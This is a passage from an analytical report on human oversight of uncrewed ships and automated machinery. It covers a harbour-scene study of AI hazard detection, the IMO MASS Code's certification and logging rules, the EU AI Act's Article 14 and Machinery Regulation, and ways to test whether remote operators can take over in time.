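The test set had 40 harbour scenes. Ten showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. They first tested how well models described the danger and a sensible response. Another language model graded the answers against descriptions written by people. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 but took 59 seconds. A faster one scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds.

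Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene, and the researchers compared the model's choice with theirs:

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, about 16 seconds | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than the simple rules, but 40 scenes are too few to be confident how much better. It made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. The comparison does not show how it would do against a full collision-avoidance system, which would use radar and other sensors as well as a camera.

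In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire in one minute. In the best case the vessel ended 19.5 metres further away, and in the worst almost a metre closer. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer on average. The gain is small partly because a vessel at 1 knot covers only about 31 metres in a minute, and all the available paths led forwards.

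The models performed worst on small, faint objects. Diver's flags accounted for far more of the poor descriptions than fires did, and models often misidentified a flag or a distant swimmer as a buoy. Sometimes a model recommended slowing down without identifying the danger. This advice looks sensible, but an operator who reads it still doesn't know that there may be divers in the water.

In the harbour demonstration, the researchers did five runs with a diver's flag. They triggered the alert by hand, so the runs did not test whether the vessel would notice the flag by itself. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. Operators wanted the display to show clearly who was in control, and preferred short labels on the camera picture to longer text beside it.

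The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably be more accurate. The system also assumes that the vessel starts from rest. A ship at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres during a 30-second wait, so it would need a simpler automatic response, such as slowing down, to cover the delay. The researchers reached the models over the internet, so on the cargo ship that lost its link, this system would get no answer and would hold its position, even beside a fire. A smaller model on board could avoid this problem, and Christensen and colleagues suggest testing one.

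### When the fallback fails

When the crewed ship Royal Majesty switched to dead reckoning, the fallback was reasonable for a short time, but the officers never noticed it. A fallback that looks like normal operation can be more dangerous than a complete failure, because nobody knows it needs attention.

Having several generators did not help the Viking Sky, because they were all short of oil in the same storm. A remotely operated ship could have a similar problem if its thrusters, anchor release and emergency radio all depended on one battery.

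After an accident with an uncrewed ship, investigators would have to find out whether the link failed, the fallback was unsuitable or the operator made a mistake. These causes can be hard to tell apart. If the ship did not act on a command in time, the operator might have hesitated, the network might have delayed the command or the ship might have rejected it as out of date. The ship and the control centre therefore each need to record when they sent, received or carried out every command, and their clocks have to agree.

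Under section 9.10 of the MASS Code, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, and companies should keep them for at least 30 days. The control centre should have tamper-proof storage for its data. Companies should also save near-miss records before the 30 days run out, including records of cases where the fallback worked, because they show how long the ship waited and how much room it had left.

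## What the rules require, and how oversight is approved

Shipping companies do not have to follow the MASS Code yet. IMO adopted it in May 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, but each country can decide whether to use it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the plan for a binding version, to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group on the Code acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it.

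IMO wants countries to use the years in between as an "experience-building phase", trying out the voluntary Code and reporting the results. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May and left it for the committee's next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of early December countries have no agreed form for their reports.

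The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, where a country's maritime administration finds other rules impracticable or insufficient. The relevant part of SOLAS generally applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. This excludes most of the vessels now in service, such as Yara Birkeland and ASKO's two ships, which stay in Norwegian waters, and the 24-metre survey vessel Reach Remote 1, which is too small. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, but much of the early experience will come from vessels the Code does not formally cover.

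### How a ship and its control centre get approved

A company that wants to run a cargo ship from shore first writes a concept of operations. This document describes where the ship will sail and in what conditions, which tasks people and software will carry out, and how people can intervene. It is the basis for the rest of the approval process, which has five steps that may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation.

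The company also carries out a risk assessment. The company has to meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, judged by criteria it agrees with the administration. Under paragraph 7.10 of the Code, it should verify that the protective measures in its risk assessment are effective. If the assessment relies on an operator to take over in an emergency, the operator is one of those measures, so the company should have to test the operator's performance as well as the equipment.

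The tests include simulations, trials of individual components and trials of the complete system. Remote operators should take an active part in the tests, in realistic scenarios, before the administration issues the certificates. For trials at sea, the administration can issue provisional certificates limited to a certain area and period. The Code also calls for extra safeguards during these trials, which could mean keeping a crew aboard a ship that will later sail without one.

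The ship and the remote operations centre have separate certificates:

| | Ship | Remote operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | One for the ship | One for each ship the centre operates |
| Accompanying record | Concept of operations, division of tasks, survey requirements, gaps in existing rules, approved centres | Concept of operations, restrictions on the centre, the connection and its accepted performance |
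| Changes that can require an extra survey | Major software updates, a new concept of operations, serious repairs, a change of centre | Major software updates, a new concept of operations, serious repairs |

A centre that runs three ships therefore needs three certificates. If an administration withdraws one, it should review that ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to that centre. This makes sense because a fault in the centre could affect all three ships. But if the other two ships fly different flags, the paragraph does not require anyone to alert the countries that issued their certificates.

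Software updates are harder to regulate. Few of the roughly 300 software changes on the drilling rig Transocean Enabler would have looked major individually. An update that reorders the alerts on a screen may leave the software stable but make the operator's job harder. But the Code calls for the company to re-evaluate the concept of operations after software changes, which gives the administration a reason to ask about such effects.

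### What would prove that a person can oversee the ship

Under the Code, operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and intervene, but there is no pass mark for any of these. One demonstration takeover by an operator who knows what is about to happen would be weak evidence of these abilities. A better test would use unannounced faults, the usual number of ships and operators several hours into a watch. It would also include hazards the software misses, so no alert sounds.

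Even a good test needs many repetitions. If operators' true failure rate were 10%, they would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure (0.9³⁰), so 30 successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 10%. Similar evidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. At half an hour each, that is 150 hours in a simulator, which is feasible for a company. It could then run fewer trials at sea to check that the simulator is realistic.

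The company could also run the same scenarios with an ordinary bridge team, to measure what is "expected of a conventional ship". This would also be fairer to remote operators, since people on a bridge can miss a great deal too, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

Examiners also have to know which situations to test. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database of hazards for this purpose. Existing safety methods treat the remote control equipment as part of the ship, so the analysis of a shore centre is tied to one vessel. The researchers would start with a generic description of what a centre and a ship do, derive categories of technical and human hazards from it, and store the analysis. A company that paired the same kind of centre with another ship could then reuse much of the work.

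Neurohr and colleagues also review methods that could fill the database. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. For a remote operator, an unsafe action might be taking over too late, and the causes might include a frozen picture or a call from another ship. The Risk-Based Assessment Tool, developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency, covers oversight in more detail. Its 19 steps include identifying when the centre must intervene and what information it needs, taking into account the operator's response time and workload.

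The database is still a concept, and even a complete one would only help an examiner decide what to test, not show that the operators pass. Reuse should also work better for technical hazards than for human ones. A video encoder fault that freezes the picture is likely to cause similar problems in any centre that uses the encoder, but the chance that an operator overlooks the frozen picture depends on training, shift length and the number of ships.

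### The master's responsibility

Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The company's safety management system should also preserve the master's overriding authority, the traditional principle that the master has the final say on safety. This authority may be harder to protect ashore, where the master may work in the same building as a manager who wants the ship to arrive on time.

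The Code is less clear about how the master delegates work. IMO's committee decided that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties at this stage. On a conventional ship, the master sleeps while a qualified officer keeps watch, and both know when the officer should call the master. If software does part of the officer's job, the company has to write equally clear conditions for calling the master. Otherwise, the master will be responsible for decisions he or she had no chance to influence.

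The committee also did not decide when one person may be master of several ships. An IMO joint working group had supported the idea in principle but wanted to discuss the conditions in detail. Germany's *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), a draft proposal, suggested postponing that discussion until the experience-building phase. The Code as adopted doesn't forbid the arrangement, but it sets no conditions for it.

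### The dispute over the human element

Germany's draft was mainly about the Code's chapter on the "human element", IMO's term for everything that affects how people work on and with ships. The Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom co-sponsored it, along with international federations of shipmasters and transport workers and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. The sponsors argued that years of drafting had not settled the chapter's purpose. They wanted to limit it to manning and training, since IMO had agreed to move the provisions on human-centred design and human-machine interaction to the chapter on system design. The International Labour Organization would handle working conditions for remote operators.

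They got most of what they wanted. The adopted chapter, called "Manning, Training and Watchkeeping", keeps many of the draft's provisions. It omits one useful sentence, which was meant to keep remote operators from being burdened with too many systems and interfaces. It does call for enough staff to avoid fatigue and for duties that keep operators attentive.

A good argument for dividing the subject up is that engineers are more likely to read requirements about screens in a chapter about system design. But each part can then be very short. The Code's section on human-centred design, for example, is a single sentence. The sponsors saw the risk of gaps and asked for a review of the whole Code using IMO's human-element checklist.

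When the committee met to adopt the Code, the Cook Islands argued that it still gave the human element too little weight, and asked how IMO would help the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who might need other work. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, but the committee put these off until the experience-building phase. IMO has therefore yet to deal with one of the subjects most relevant to oversight.

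Training was also contentious. Remote operators should be qualified to at least the level required by STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. But each administration may decide whether to treat a shore centre as an extension of the ship's bridge, which would make the convention's watchkeeping rules apply there. One delegation thought more experience of how such centres perform was needed before deciding this. IMO agreed to set general provisions now, develop guidance during the experience-building phase and adopt binding standards later.

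### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a more general rule, requiring the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, those people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. They should also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Requiring a safe state is important for ships and wells because stopping may put them in more danger.

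Article 14 also requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system. The MASS Code's list of what operators should be able to do does not include automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, however, since people can know that they over-trust a system and still do it.

Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the equipment on ships. Annex I of the AI Act divides products that already have their own EU safety laws into Section A and Section B. AI safety components in Section A products can fall under the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems, but marine equipment is in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few articles, not including Article 14, apply to Section B products.

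Comparable requirements may still reach ships through the law on marine equipment. According to this year's amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), the Section B laws will "in due course" take over requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but it gives no date for ships. The marine equipment law covers equipment placed on board, so it would not obviously apply to software in a control centre ashore. Until then, the amendment lets EU countries allow real-world tests of Section B systems against those requirements, which could produce some early evidence about oversight.

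### Cranes and drilling machinery

Cranes were treated differently until July 2026 because machinery was in Section A. The amendment moved machinery to Section B from 27 July, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission must write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. An AI camera system that detects people near a crane will therefore eventually have to meet an equivalent of Article 14 under machinery law.

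The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own rule on supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate and complete view of what the machine is doing and warns of dangers that need intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This rule is more concrete than Article 14 and could apply to some automated yard cranes.

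The regulation excludes seagoing ships and mobile offshore units, together with the machinery installed on them. The same model of crane can therefore come under different rules depending on where it stands:

| Equipment | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Possible source of similar requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment on a ship | Generally not | Changes to the law on marine equipment, with no date |
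| Crane on a quay or fixed platform | No | Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 |
| Drilling machinery on land or on a fixed platform | No | Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 |
| Crane or drilling machinery on a mobile rig | Generally not | Maritime and petroleum rules |

The AI Act could still apply directly to particular components through other product laws, such as the one on equipment for explosive atmospheres. Norway is outside the EU and adopts such laws through the European Economic Area, so they may take effect there on different dates.

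### Norwegian rules on control rooms

Johnsen and Park write that Norway's management regulations for the petroleum industry mandate ISO 11064, an international standard for designing control centres. Standards in the guidelines to the country's petroleum regulations usually serve as a benchmark, and a company may choose another solution if it can show that the alternative is at least as good.

Under ISO 11064, designers first define the control centre's purpose, then analyse the tasks and divide them between people and machines. They settle the layout, desks and displays only after that, and collect feedback once the centre is running. This order makes it less likely that a company will buy the screens first and expect operators to adapt.

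Johnsen and Park point out that standards like this rarely identify the practical techniques designers need. They recommend safety-critical task analysis, in which designers break a task, such as closing a blowout preventer, into steps and ask what each step requires and how it could fail. At the Oklahoma well, such an analysis would have shown that the driller might not have time to walk to the controls.

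Legal requirements seem to influence companies. Johnsen and Park cite a 2015 HSE report that found regulation on human factors had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider them. But the Transocean Enabler was already subject to Norway's rules when auditors found six breaches on board. These could have gone unnoticed without inspectors who examine how people work there.

### Human oversight or meaningful human control

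Johnsen and Park argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, is a more useful goal than the AI Act's "human oversight". They define it as the ability of a whole system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of what humans can do. The definition therefore covers equipment design, how a company staffs and runs the operation, and what it learns from accidents.

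This goal is useful mainly because it directs attention to causes outside the control room. A crane supervisor with a clear display and a working stop button may still be in the eleventh hour of a shift, or be dealing with a fault the company has seen before and never fixed. Johnsen and Park also rank remedies by effectiveness. Removing a hazard comes first, and alarms and displays rank one step above procedures and training. By this ranking, keeping people out from under a load is better than giving the supervisor a sharper picture of them.

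They would also judge a new system by both how mature the technology is and how ready people are to use it. A navigation system could work flawlessly in trials and still not be ready if nobody had trained the operators or tested the screens with them.

The narrower term also has advantages. A regulator can put a supervisor in front of a system, introduce a fault and see whether the supervisor notices it and can stop the machine. Testing whether an entire organisation can avoid accidents is much harder, and a company with an impressive training programme might pass even though its operators had no effective way to intervene. "Control" may also overstate what a person can do when software has to act within seconds, before anyone could understand what was happening.

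Johnsen and Park's contrast is also a little unfair to the AI Act. Article 14 is itself a design requirement, and other articles cover risk management and the training and authority of the people who oversee the system. Their evidence, drawn from literature, interviews, workshops and case studies, supports many of their recommendations but can't show that companies using the broader term have fewer accidents. A regulator could do both, testing oversight before approving a system and auditing staffing and learning once the system is in use.

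### Rules without numbers

Somebody has to decide how good the oversight must be. IMO made the MASS Code largely goal-based to avoid unintended barriers to new technology. The code describes the result and leaves the method to the company.

The objection is that words such as "ample" and "sufficient" allow weak oversight. If a company gives its operators 60 seconds to take over and calls this ample, the administration needs enough expertise to disagree. Delegations at IMO warned that many developing countries are short of such expertise. Shipowners can also choose where to register their ships, so the least demanding administration could set the standard for many of them.

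Universal limits would have drawbacks too, because ships need such different takeover times. Companies might also train operators merely to meet the limit, for example by teaching them to acknowledge alerts quickly, before understanding them.

A better approach would be for each company to propose its own numbers, prove them in trials and have the administration write them into the certificate. The Code already requires the control centre's record to include the data link performance that the administration has accepted, but it has no corresponding entry for the operators. Such an entry could give the maximum number of ships per person, the time allowed for a takeover and the share of unannounced trials in which operators took over in time. IMO's committee could ask countries for the same figures in its planned reporting form, to get some evidence for setting limits in the binding Code.
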